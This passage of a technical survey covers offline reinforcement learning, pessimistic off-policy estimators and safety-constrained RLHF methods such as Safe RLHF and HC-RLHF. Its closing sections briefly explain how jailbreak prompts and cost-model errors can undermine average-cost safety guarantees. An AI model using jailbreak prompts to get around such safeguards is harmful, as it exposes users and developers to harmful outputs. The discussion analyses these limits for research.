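$$\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^* \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

where $d^{\pi^*}$ is how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair and $\mu$ is that pair's share of the data. Suppose there are 100 actions, the best one makes up half the records, and the other 99 share the rest equally. $C^*$ is 2, but the corresponding number for covering every policy is 198.

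For sequences of decisions with $S$ states and $N$ records, they proved that the loss is at most about $\sqrt{SC^*/((1-\gamma)^5N)}$ unless the data come almost entirely from an expert. With 25 states, $C^* = 2$ and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound requires about 500 billion records to guarantee a loss of at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their lower bound on the number of records any algorithm needs is about 25 million. Steier reports that later work settled the best possible rate for model-based methods in finite problems.

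Rashidinejad and colleagues note that this argument works for any comparison policy the data cover, not only the optimal one. The data always cover the behaviour policy, so if the baseline produced the records, pessimism also limits how far the new policy can fall below the baseline.

Pessimism isn't always the best use of the data. If an analyst knows that the best action appears in more than half the records, they can choose the most common action, with an error that shrinks exponentially with $N$. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that, for a single repeated decision, no setting of $\delta$ makes the lower-bound rule optimal both in this case and when the best action is rarer.

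### When pessimism beats the naive choice

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain the advantage with a general inequality. If an algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimate $\hat J$, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \min_\pi\Big(\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\big] + \big[J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)\big]\Big) + \max_\pi\big(\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big).$$

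One good policy whose estimate isn't much too low is enough to make the minimum small, but the maximum is small only if no policy's estimate is much too high. Full pessimism removes the maximum but counts a good policy's uncertainty twice.

Buckman and colleagues argue that pessimism suits most real problems, because good policies are rare and the data contain little information about most policies. A naive algorithm will therefore overrate some of the many bad policies and probably choose one of them. But they conclude that the best degree of pessimism usually lies between none and full. If the data cover all policies about equally well, pessimism penalises them by similar amounts and changes few choices.

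Buckman and colleagues show that a method may never reach the optimal policy, even with unlimited data, if it penalizes distance from the recorded policy without accounting for the number of records. CQL has the same weakness if $\alpha$ stays fixed.

### When coverage is not enough

When there are very many states, an algorithm can't learn each state's value separately, so it has to choose from a class of candidate value functions. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved that good data coverage and a small class containing the right function are not enough.

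They constructed problems with two actions and a class of two functions that includes the correct values for every policy. The data cover every policy, with a ratio of at most 16. Even so, any algorithm needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, or it will do much worse than the optimal policy on some of these problems. The data include states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading patterns that hide how the reachable states behave.

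A second construction uses only data that real policies could have produced. In this construction, the number of records needed grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the effective length of a run. The usual way to avoid this growth is to assume that updating any function in the class gives another function in the class. This assumption is fragile because adding a single function to the class can make it false.

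This difficulty does not arise in the linear problems that Jin and colleagues study, because their rewards and transitions are both linear in known features. Steier warns that linear guarantees can give false confidence when applied to arbitrary features from a deep network.

### Is a pessimistic policy safe?

The theorems require penalties at least as large as the model's errors, and neural networks rarely provide them. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that Yu and colleagues tried only one uncertainty measure in practice, the largest amount of randomness that any network in the group predicts. Predicted randomness is different from uncertainty caused by too little data. A model trained on a million tosses of a fair coin correctly predicts a lot of randomness, even though its estimate of the odds is very accurate.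 The networks may also all make the same wrong prediction, with little randomness, about an action missing from the data.

*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that in practice MOPO often fails to match expert performance, even when the data contain it. In theory, MOPO should only improve on the recorded policy if its uncertainty estimates are accurate and $\lambda$ is well chosen.

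The strength of the penalty is harder to choose for a hospital than for researchers, who can run each candidate policy in a simulator and keep the setting that works. The hospital would have to try each policy on patients. If it has enough data and knows how likely each recorded action was to be chosen, it could instead evaluate one candidate with the 2015 test, which doesn't depend on the penalty.

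A low estimate of reward also does not account for a separate cost. If thousands of records show that a drug dose works well and often causes bleeding, the penalty on that dose is close to zero, because the data leave little doubt about its reward. Caution about harm requires a high estimate of cost as well as a low estimate of reward. A high estimate of cost is difficult to obtain if the records contain no harm, since a network trained on them will learn to predict a cost of zero everywhere. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this case by using a description of the constraint in addition to the records.

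### Offline benchmarks with a cost limit

The main benchmark for offline learning with a separate cost is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which has 38 tasks with simulated robots and cars. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is within a set limit. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests each task under three limits, while many later comparisons use a single strict one.

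*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods on 26 of the tasks. The limit was 10 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 on the others. Each result is an average over three training runs, with 20 test episodes per run. In the table, a return of 0 matches the worst recorded episode and 1 matches the best.

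| Method | Tasks over the limit | Highest cost, as a multiple of the limit | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the data | 26 of 26 | 19.5 | 0.53 |
| BCQ-Lag | 25 of 26 | 57.1 | 0.60 |
| COptiDICE | 24 of 26 | 23.6 | 0.50 |
| CDT | 16 of 26 | 12.9 | 0.49 |
| CPQ | 14 of 26 | 40.1 | 0.09 |
| LSPC | 11 of 26 | 3.4 | 0.51 |
| FISOR | 0 of 26 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| FOCAL | 0 of 26 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

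BCQ-Lag adds a Lagrangian penalty on cost to a method that stays close to the data, and it exceeded the cost limit on all but one task. CPQ penalizes unfamiliar actions as well as unsafe ones. It met the limit on all nine driving tasks, but only because it hardly did them; its return on each was below that of the worst recorded episode.

FISOR, from 2024, and FOCAL, the new method of Keswani and colleagues, estimate the worst violation still to come from each state rather than an average cost, much like the filters that separate states where a violation can still be avoided from those where it can't. Where the estimate implies that a violation is avoidable, training raises the return, and elsewhere it only reduces the violation. FOCAL trains two networks to estimate reward and two to estimate danger, then pessimistically uses the lower reward estimate and the higher danger estimate. When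 it acts, it generates several candidate actions, discards those that look unsafe and takes the most rewarding of the rest. If none looks safe, it takes the least dangerous.

A method can keep its average cost under the limit on every task and still produce unsafe policies. On one navigation task, FOCAL's average cost was 0.65 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three training runs. Costs can't be negative, so one of the three policies must have had an average cost of about 1.9 times the limit. A user who trained only once could have gotten that policy and, without a simulator, would have discovered the problem only after deploying it.

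## Estimators designed for tight guarantees (from 2021)

Researchers long compared estimators by their mean squared error, an average over all possible data sets. But an estimator with a small average error can still be badly wrong on one data set in a hundred, and someone with one data set and one decision to make has more reason to care about these rare errors than about the average. Since 2021, researchers have designed estimators to keep the rare errors small.

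The guaranteed error depends on how often extreme values occur. For an average of normally distributed measurements, the error grows roughly with $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of a larger error. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% makes the guaranteed error about 1.5 times as large. If a few extreme values dominate the average, the error can grow with $\sqrt{1/\delta}$, and the same increase in confidence makes it about 7 times as large.

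### A limit that no estimator can beat

Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, proved a lower limit on the high-confidence error. Let $I_2$ be the mean squared importance weight, which is 1 if the two policies are identical and about 81 in the two-action example. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then for any estimator there is a problem on which, with probability at least $\delta$, the error is at least

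$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\sqrt{\frac{I_2\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The theorem requires $\delta < 1/4$, $I_2 \geq 3$ and at least $\ln(1/\delta)$ records. It implies that no estimator can remove the dependence on how far the target policy departs from the behaviour policy.

The proof uses only two outcomes. Suppose outcome A has a probability of 43% under the target policy but only 0.23% under the behaviour policy, which makes $I_2$ about 81. Outcome B always has a reward of 0. The reward for A is +1 in one version of the problem and −1 in the other, so the target policy's value is either +0.43 or −0.43. About 10% of data sets with 1,000 records contain no A, and these look the same in both versions. Any estimate from such a data set is at least 0.43 away from one of the two values. In at least one version, an error of at least 0.43 therefore has a probability of at least 5%. The general formula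 gives only 0.20 for these figures, because the proof rounds down several times to keep the expression simple.

With continuous actions such as drug doses, $I_2$ can be infinite. Metelli and colleagues also cover that case by using a lower power of the weights, but the limit then shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### Why plain weights miss the limit

In the worst case, the mean squared error of plain importance sampling is within a constant factor of the best any estimator can achieve, but its rare errors are much larger than they need to be. Metelli and colleagues show this with a problem whose true value is 0 and whose rare outcomes give a reward of +1 or −1. With $I_2$ at 81 and 1,000 records, more than 1% of data sets contain a single record with a weight of about 1,700, which pushes the estimate to 1.7 or −1.7. In a version with rarer outcomes, more than 0.1% of data sets give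 an error of at least 5.4, although no policy's value can exceed 1.

Self-normalized weights keep the estimate within the range of the rewards. But once there are enough records (about 8,000 in this example at the 1% level), the estimate's worst-case error depends on $\delta$ in the same way and is only guaranteed to be about half as large.

The power-mean correction replaces each weight by a generalized average of the weight and 1. Its simplest version is

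$$w_\lambda = \frac{w}{1-\lambda+\lambda w}, \qquad \lambda = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{I_2\, n}}.$$

The corrected weight can't exceed $1/\lambda$. Unlike a clipped weight, it changes smoothly with the policy, so it is easier to use in gradient-based training. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is too high by no more than $\frac{7}{3}\sqrt{2I_2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, and the same bound holds for estimates that are too low. This matches the lower limit except for a constant factor of about 8. Reducing the error bound by that factor would take about 65 times as many records.

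The guarantee requires $I_2$ to be finite and known. Metelli and colleagues also give a way to choose $\lambda$ from the data, but its guarantee requires a finite mean cubed weight and at least on the order of $I_2^7$ records, which is about 23 trillion in the two-action example. Their experiments used a setting for which the theorem would require infinitely many records.

The data-driven version nevertheless did best in a simulation with normally distributed actions and rewards between −100 and 100. With 1,000 records, its average error was 2.1, compared with 3.5 for the theoretical $\lambda$, 4.2 for clipping, 5.1 for self-normalized weights and 5.8 for plain weights. Another test looked for rare, large errors using 5,000 samples of 30 records from the glass classification data set. The plain estimate was off by more than 5 in 2% of samples, although the true value was between 0 and 1.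 The corrected estimate, with the theoretical $\lambda$, was never that far off. Across 11 classification data sets, its errors were close to those of self-normalized weights.

A tight guarantee in both directions does not make an estimator pessimistic. The power-mean correction raises any weight below 1, so it can overestimate a policy's value on average. In the two-action example, if action A has reward 1 and action B has reward 0, the target policy's value is 0.10, but the estimate with $\lambda = 0.1$ averages 0.11.

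### A common form for pessimistic estimators

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, describe a whole family of estimators that are pessimistic on average. They use a cost $c$ between −1 and 0, which is just the reward with its sign reversed and not a separate measure of harm. An estimator belongs to the family if it replaces each weighted cost $wc$ by a number between $wc$ and 0. In terms of a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, it replaces $wr$ by some $g$ with

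$$0 \le g \le wr.$$

By the same argument as for clipping, the expected estimate then can't exceed the policy's value.

The table applies several transformations, with illustrative settings, to one record of each action from the two-action example, assuming a reward of 1. Here $\pi$ and $b$ are the action's probabilities under the target and behaviour policies. The large weight is 0.9/0.01 and the small one is 0.1/0.99.

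| Transformation | Formula | Large weight | Small weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\pi/b$ | 90.0 | 0.101 |
| Clipping | $\min(w, 10)$ | 10.0 | 0.101 |
| Exponential smoothing | $\pi/b^{0.5}$ | 9.0 | 0.101 |
| Implicit exploration | $\pi/(b+0.05)$ | 15.0 | 0.096 |
| Optimistic shrinkage | $400w/(w^2+400)$ | 4.2 | 0.101 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | $10\ln(1+0.1w)$ | 23.0 | 0.101 |
| Power mean (not in the family) | $w/(0.9+0.1w)$ | 9.1 | 0.111 |

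Exponential smoothing (Aouali et al., 2023) raises the behaviour policy's probability to a power below 1. Implicit exploration, which Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini analysed for offline learning, adds a constant to that probability, so it also lowers small weights slightly. Optimistic shrinkage is pessimistic despite its name. It reduces the largest weights so strongly that they can end up smaller than moderate ones. For example, when a weight of 20 becomes 10, a weight of 90 becomes less than 10.

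Logarithmic smoothing, the new estimator of Sakhi and colleagues, sets no maximum weight, but very large weights grow only slowly. With the rewards of 0.5 and 0.8 from the original two-action example, its average estimate is 0.26, which is twice the 0.13 from clipping at 10 but still far below the true value of 0.77.

The choice of an estimator's parameter can matter as much as its formula. Metelli and colleagues tested optimistic shrinkage on the letter data set, choosing its parameter by minimizing a bound on its mean squared error. With 20,000 records, its average error was still 0.34, compared with 0.01 for plain weights.

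*Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) addresses weighted rewards with such extreme values that their variance may be infinite. The estimator combines all the records in $-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-\lambda w_i r_i}\big)$ rather than transforming them one at a time, and the result never exceeds the plain average. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and one B among 100 records, the estimate is 0.15.

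### Why the best bound uses a logarithm

Sakhi and colleagues derived a confidence bound for the whole family and then looked for the transformation that made it tightest. The logarithmic version has a short proof. Let $X_i = w_i r_i$. The average of $1+\lambda X_i$ is at most $1+\lambda J(\pi)$, so the product over $n$ independent records averages at most $(1+\lambda J(\pi))^n$. A non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its average with probability at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

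$$\sum_{i=1}^n \ln(1+\lambda X_i) \;\le\; n\ln\big(1+\lambda J(\pi)\big) + \ln(1/\delta).$$

Dividing by $\lambda n$ turns the left side into the logarithmic smoothing estimate $\hat J_{\text{LS}}$. Since $\ln(1+\lambda J(\pi))$ is at most $\lambda J(\pi)$, this gives a simple lower bound:

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J_{\text{LS}} - \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

Solving the inequality for $J(\pi)$ exactly gives a slightly higher bound.

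Clipping comes from using only part of the logarithm. For a transformed reward $g$, the series begins

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(1+\lambda g) = g - \frac{\lambda g^2}{2} + \frac{\lambda^2 g^3}{3} - \cdots$$

Stopping after the second term gives a lower value, so the bound remains valid, but it depends only on the mean and mean square of the transformed rewards. The two-term expression rises until $g = 1/\lambda$ and then falls. Since $g$ can be anything from 0 to $X$, the best choice is to clip the weighted reward at $1/\lambda$, giving $g = \min(X, 1/\lambda)$. This is the same as clipping the weight only if rewards are 0 or 1. With the full logarithm, a larger $g$ always raises the bound, so the best choice is $X$, and only the logarithm limits the effect of extreme records. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and a weighted reward of 90, the record contributes 5 to the two-term bound and 23 to the full bound.

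For a fixed $\lambda$, the exact version of this bound rejects the same values as the skeptic's betting game described earlier, with a suitable stake for each value. In the two-action example, it therefore also needs about 3,200 records to show that the target policy is better, using the best $\lambda$, about 0.0083. With the default $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ it needs about 4,800, and the 2015 bound needs about 9,400.

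Sakhi and colleagues used a classification data set called kropt to compare bounds, turning it into single decisions much as Dudík and colleagues had done. The table shows the gap between each bound and the true value, as a fraction of the true value.

| Bound | 256 records | 1,024 records | 16,384 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized weights | 1.000 | 0.794 | 0.257 |
| Clipping, empirical Bernstein | 0.917 | 0.554 | 0.138 |
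| Implicit exploration | 0.373 | 0.226 | 0.041 |
| Clipping, two-term bound | 0.364 | 0.240 | 0.049 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.362 | 0.213 | 0.035 |

Most of the gain comes from replacing the Bernstein inequality rather than from the choice between clipping and logarithms. Logarithmic smoothing also gave the tightest bounds across about 500 combinations of data sets, policies and noise levels. Sakhi and colleagues prove that its bound is never worse than the implicit exploration bound with the same $\lambda$, and that the difference is largest when there are few records or the target policy spreads its choices widely.

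Kuzborskij and colleagues (2021) derive the bound for self-normalized weights by measuring how much the estimate would change if one record were different. With 256 records, the gap is 1.000, so the bound guarantees only that the value is at least zero. Metelli and colleagues add that this bound is not guaranteed to tighten at the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate.

Another approach, empirical likelihood, uses the fact that importance weights must average 1. Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro applied it to contextual bandits in 2020. The method allows for unseen records with large weights and returns the lowest value consistent with the data. Its confidence level is guaranteed only in the limit of infinite data, so it is semi-safe in the 2015 sense.

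### Choosing a policy with the same data

The 2015 algorithm needed held-out records because its bound doesn't hold for a policy chosen by searching the same data. A bound that holds for every candidate policy at once makes the held-out test unnecessary, so a program can use all the records for learning.

Replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(m/\delta)$ extends the bound to a list of $m$ policies. The correction is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest lower bound is also the one with the highest logarithmic smoothing estimate. As with the pessimistic algorithms of the previous section, the possible loss depends on how well the data cover the best policy.

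Sakhi and colleagues tested policy selection on 11 data sets with 10 random seeds each. The candidates were a flawed behaviour policy, a near-ideal policy and two policies learned from the data. Choosing by plain or self-normalized estimates sometimes picked a policy worse than the behaviour policy. Pessimistic selection never did so in the 110 trials. Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as self-normalized estimates did.

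A search over continuous parameters has infinitely many candidates. Swaminathan and Joachims addressed this in 2015 with counterfactual risk minimization, the forerunner of these learning methods. They derived a bound for all policies in a class from clipped weights and the empirical Bernstein inequality, which led them to choose the policy that maximizes

$$\hat J_{\text{clip}}(\pi) - \kappa\sqrt{\frac{V(\pi)}{n}},$$

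where $V$ is the sample variance of the clipped weighted rewards and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hospital with 50 records shows why this helps. One success with a rare dose gives an estimate of 2, but the variance is 200, so even without clipping a penalty with $\kappa = 1$ reduces the score to 0. The bound also contains a measure of how complex the policy class is, which is often impossible to compute.

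PAC-Bayesian bounds replace that measure with a distance from a starting point. They treat a policy as a random draw of parameters from a distribution $Q$, followed by the action those parameters select. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes another distribution $P$, usually one that reproduces the behaviour policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ then satisfies

$$J(\pi_Q) \;\ge\; \hat J_{\text{lin}}(\pi_Q) - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

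Here $\hat J_{\text{lin}}$ is a variant of logarithmic smoothing that averages $\frac{\pi}{\lambda}\ln(1+\lambda r/b)$, because the proof requires an estimate that is linear in the policy.

The KL divergence corrects for searching over many policies. If $P$ gives 20 policies equal probability and $Q$ selects one of them, the divergence is $\ln 20$, the same correction as for a list of 20. For normal distributions with the same spread, moving the average parameters by $k$ standard deviations adds $k^2/2$, so the correction is finite even with infinitely many policies. Since the bound covers every $Q$, it remains valid when a program searches for the policy with the highest bound. The theorem behind the bus-routing method Hi-CoLA lacked this property.

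The learning experiments used four data sets and 200 combinations of behaviour policy and random seed. The table gives the results as a share of the gap between the behaviour policy and a perfect one. Its figures come from an earlier version of the paper by Sakhi and colleagues.

| Bound maximized | Guaranteed improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Clipping with a correction to reduce variance | 21.3% | 33.6% |
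| Exponential smoothing | 7.8% | 29.4% |
| Implicit exploration | 24.7% | 36.7% |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 26.3% | 36.8% |

These guarantees are large enough to be useful, unlike those for SPIBB at its working settings. Logarithmic smoothing gave slightly larger guarantees than implicit exploration, but the two methods produced equally good policies.

### Long runs, estimated probabilities and tuning

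Nearly all these results concern single decisions. The proof for logarithmic smoothing also works for whole runs if $w$ is the run's weight and $r$ is its return, rescaled to between 0 and 1. But $I_2$, the mean squared weight, can be very large for long runs. For the two policies of Precup and colleagues, it is about 4.8 million after 50 steps. The lower limit of Metelli and colleagues then implies that guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes at least 240 million runs in the worst case. Avoiding this requires additional assumptions, such as a model of how states change.

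Like the 2015 bound, these bounds require exact probabilities for the recorded actions. Logarithmic smoothing with $\lambda = 0.1$ reduces the effect of a 25% error in a weight of 90 to about 9%, but it barely reduces the effect of an error in a small weight.

Like the 2015 clipping threshold, $\lambda$ must not depend on the data used for the bound. An analyst can try 10 values by adding $\ln 10$ to $\ln(1/\delta)$. The requirement that rewards have one sign also excludes doubly robust estimators, whose correction terms can be negative. Sakhi and colleagues leave this case and sequences of decisions to future work.

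Their learning guarantee covers one fixed batch of data. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) points out that this guarantee doesn't allow retraining on all past data when a new batch arrives, and develops one that does.

### A million actions

Online shops and streaming services may choose among a million items. Aouali and Sakhi (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, presented at ICML 2026, that the main obstacle at this scale is training, not the accuracy of the estimator.

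Aouali and Sakhi start from the fact that when a program maximizes an importance-weighted estimate, each record's influence on training is proportional to its current weight. Suppose a new policy starts by choosing evenly among a million items. An item that the old policy showed 1% of the time has a weight of 0.0001, so even a very good result for that item barely changes the policy. They prove that in some problems training stays stuck for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions. The number of poor solutions where training can stop permanently may grow exponentially.

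They recommend maximizing a weighted log-likelihood instead:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{r_i}{\max(b_i, \tau)}\,\ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The logarithm keeps a record's influence from disappearing when the policy rarely chooses the action in that record. The objective is also concave for policies that score each action with a linear function of fixed features, so it has no local maxima worse than the global one. With unlimited data and a policy class flexible enough to represent the solution, the learned policy's most probable action is the one that clipped importance sampling would select.

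This equivalence means it inherits the bias of clipping. In one of the paper's examples, three actions have mean rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the old policy chooses them 0.2%, 0.3% and 99.5% of the time. With $\tau = 0.001$, the learned policy most often chooses the best action. With $\tau = 0.01$ it most often chooses the second best, and with $\tau = 0.05$ the worst.

Aouali and Sakhi tested several objectives on recommendation data sets with 60,000, 200,000 and 1 million items. The log-likelihood objectives produced better policies than the importance-weighted ones on all three, and were much less sensitive to batch size and learning rate. A comparison of two existing methods, OffCEM and POTEC, supports their explanation. The two have the same theoretical optimum, but POTEC, which groups similar items and learns only which group to choose, consistently did better. Restricting the policy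 to items the old policy could choose also made training more stable.

The log-likelihood objectives estimate a policy's value so inaccurately that the paper leaves them out of its chart of estimation errors. Aouali and Sakhi therefore warn against using them to evaluate or choose between policies. A company could still train a policy with these objectives, then use a logarithmic smoothing bound on held-out records to decide whether to deploy it.

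Aouali's doctoral thesis, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), also develops a reward model that shares information between related actions and can learn about actions the old policy never took. The model's guarantee limits the average loss over problems drawn from an assumed prior distribution, which is weaker than a high-confidence bound for the problem at hand.

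## Safety constraints in training language models (from 2023)

Researchers can evaluate a language model more directly than a dosing rule. They can send it test prompts and examine the answers before anyone acts on them, without old records or importance weights. Measuring harm is harder because nobody can read every answer that training produces. Developers train a second network to score the answers, so any safety guarantee depends on how accurate those scores are.

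### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. If one answer scores $z$ points higher than another, the reward model estimates the probability that annotators prefer it as $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is 88% for a 2-point difference. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the starting model.

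A single score mixes helpfulness with harm. Refusing a dangerous request is harmless but unhelpful, and annotators who have to pick one overall winner must weigh the two themselves. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to rank answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and to label an answer harmful if it posed a risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model $R$. The harm data train a separate cost model $C$. For a pair in which annotators found $y$ more harmful than $y'$, its training loss is

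$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(y)-C(y')\big) - \ln\sigma\big(s\,C(y)\big) - \ln\sigma\big(s'\,C(y')\big),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The first term puts the two answers in order. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average instead:

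$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le \tau.$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer and $\tau$ is a limit of zero or less. They solved this with the Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty on cost while the average cost is above $\tau$.

Safe RLHF trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. From the second round, researchers also attacked the current model to find prompts that still led to harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The new prompts and labels probably account for part of that drop. A comparison with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, is a better test of the constraint itself. Very low and very high penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness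 at the expense of the other, and penalties of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

The measurements of harm were imperfect. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83% of test answers correctly, and annotators agreed with one another about safety only 66.53% of the time.

### A strict limit in training and a test afterwards

Safe RLHF aims for a limit but doesn't say how likely the finished model is to meet it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added the split-data safety test of Seldonian algorithms. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a candidate model on one set of prompts and has it answer a second, held-out set. It then returns the candidate only if

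$$\bar C + \frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}}{\sqrt{n}}\, S \;\le\; \tau,$$

where $\bar C$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs of the $n$ test answers, and $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. The left side is an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If it is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found". (The algorithm as printed compares the bound with zero, which is correct only when $\tau$ is zero.)

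A candidate trained to sit exactly at the limit would usually fail this test. HC-RLHF therefore trains with a larger safety margin, replacing the factor in front of $S$ with

$$K(\delta) = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $B$ is the number of answers in a training batch. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment. With $\delta = 0.1$, 4,000 test prompts and, for illustration, a batch of 64, the average cost must stay 0.69 standard deviations below the limit in training but only 0.02 below it in the test. The extra margin also allows for overfitting, since training adjusts the model many times to the same prompts.

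Because the candidate itself generates the test answers, a bound that assumes much less than the t-test is practical. If all costs lay within a range of 100 points and had a standard deviation of 20, the t-test would add about 0.4 points to the average cost of 4,000 answers. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues offer as an alternative, would add about 1.7 points. The same inequality was useless in the mountain-car test, which used importance weights.

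### What 30 clean trials can show

Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, a permitted failure rate of 10% and a cost limit of zero. They repeated the procedure 30 times on training sets of 1,000 prompts. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and all 30 had an average cost under the limit on a large separate data set.

If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of 30 trials without a failure is $(1-p)^{30}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is 9.5%, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. A method that failed 5% of the time would have no failures in 21% of such experiments. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 trials without a failure. The training sets were resampled from the same data, so the trials were not fully independent and the real evidence is somewhat weaker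 than calculated here.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how well the safety test works, because no candidate was unsafe. It does show that training with a large margin produced models under the limit. To check the test, researchers would have to run it on models slightly over the limit and count how many passed.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter model, using 4,000 prompts for the safety test. Both methods met cost limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met the two strictest limits, −9 and −12. This was a single trial, and the published results give only pass or fail, so Safe RLHF may have missed by very little. A method that targets the limit itself would probably land slightly above it some of the time.

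The margin didn't make the answers less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee, like any limit on average cost, allows a few very harmful answers. If 5% of a model's answers had a cost of 100 and the rest had a cost of −10, the upper bound on average cost from 4,000 test prompts would typically be about −4.0, which satisfies a limit of zero.

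Changes in the prompts can also break the guarantee, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model's answers have an average cost of 50 on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around its safeguards, and −5 on all others. If 1% of the test prompts are jailbreaks, the overall average is −4.45, but it rises above zero once jailbreaks make up more than about 9% of the prompts. A malicious user sends only jailbreaks, so the average over ordinary users is a poor guide to what that user can obtain.

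The proof also requires the average cost to be normally distributed, so the method is "semi-safe" in the 2015 sense. This is the least serious of the problems, because with thousands of test answers the normal approximation is good unless rare costs are enormous.

The safety test accounts for the limited number of prompts but treats each score as correct, so errors in the cost model matter more. If the cost model gives a harmful kind of answer a safe score, such as −10, adding test prompts only increases confidence in the wrong average.

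Another weakness of HC-RLHF is that its cost model learns from comparisons alone, without the two label terms in Safe RLHF's loss. Adding 10 to every score would leave the differences between scores unchanged, so the training data don't determine where zero lies. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also describes training the cost model on comparisons alone, and its starting model had an average cost of about zero. A limit of zero would then require only that training not make the model more harmful on average. If the starting model's average cost was also about zero in the 30 trials, their limit was easy to meet.

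### The reply of Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons are the wrong way to train a cost model. They expect the comparisons to dominate the labels and push the cost of some harmless answers above zero, because five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published applies the labels of both answers in every pair, so the labels keep the same share of the loss however many answers there are.

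Their experiments are more persuasive. When an answer told a novelist to call a locksmith, Safe RLHF's cost model rated it unsafe, apparently because it mentioned picking a lock. Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, the cost model accepted only 94 as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. This is far worse than its 86% accuracy on the original test data. Besides sensitivity to keywords, unfamiliar prompts or a misplaced threshold may explain part of the difference.

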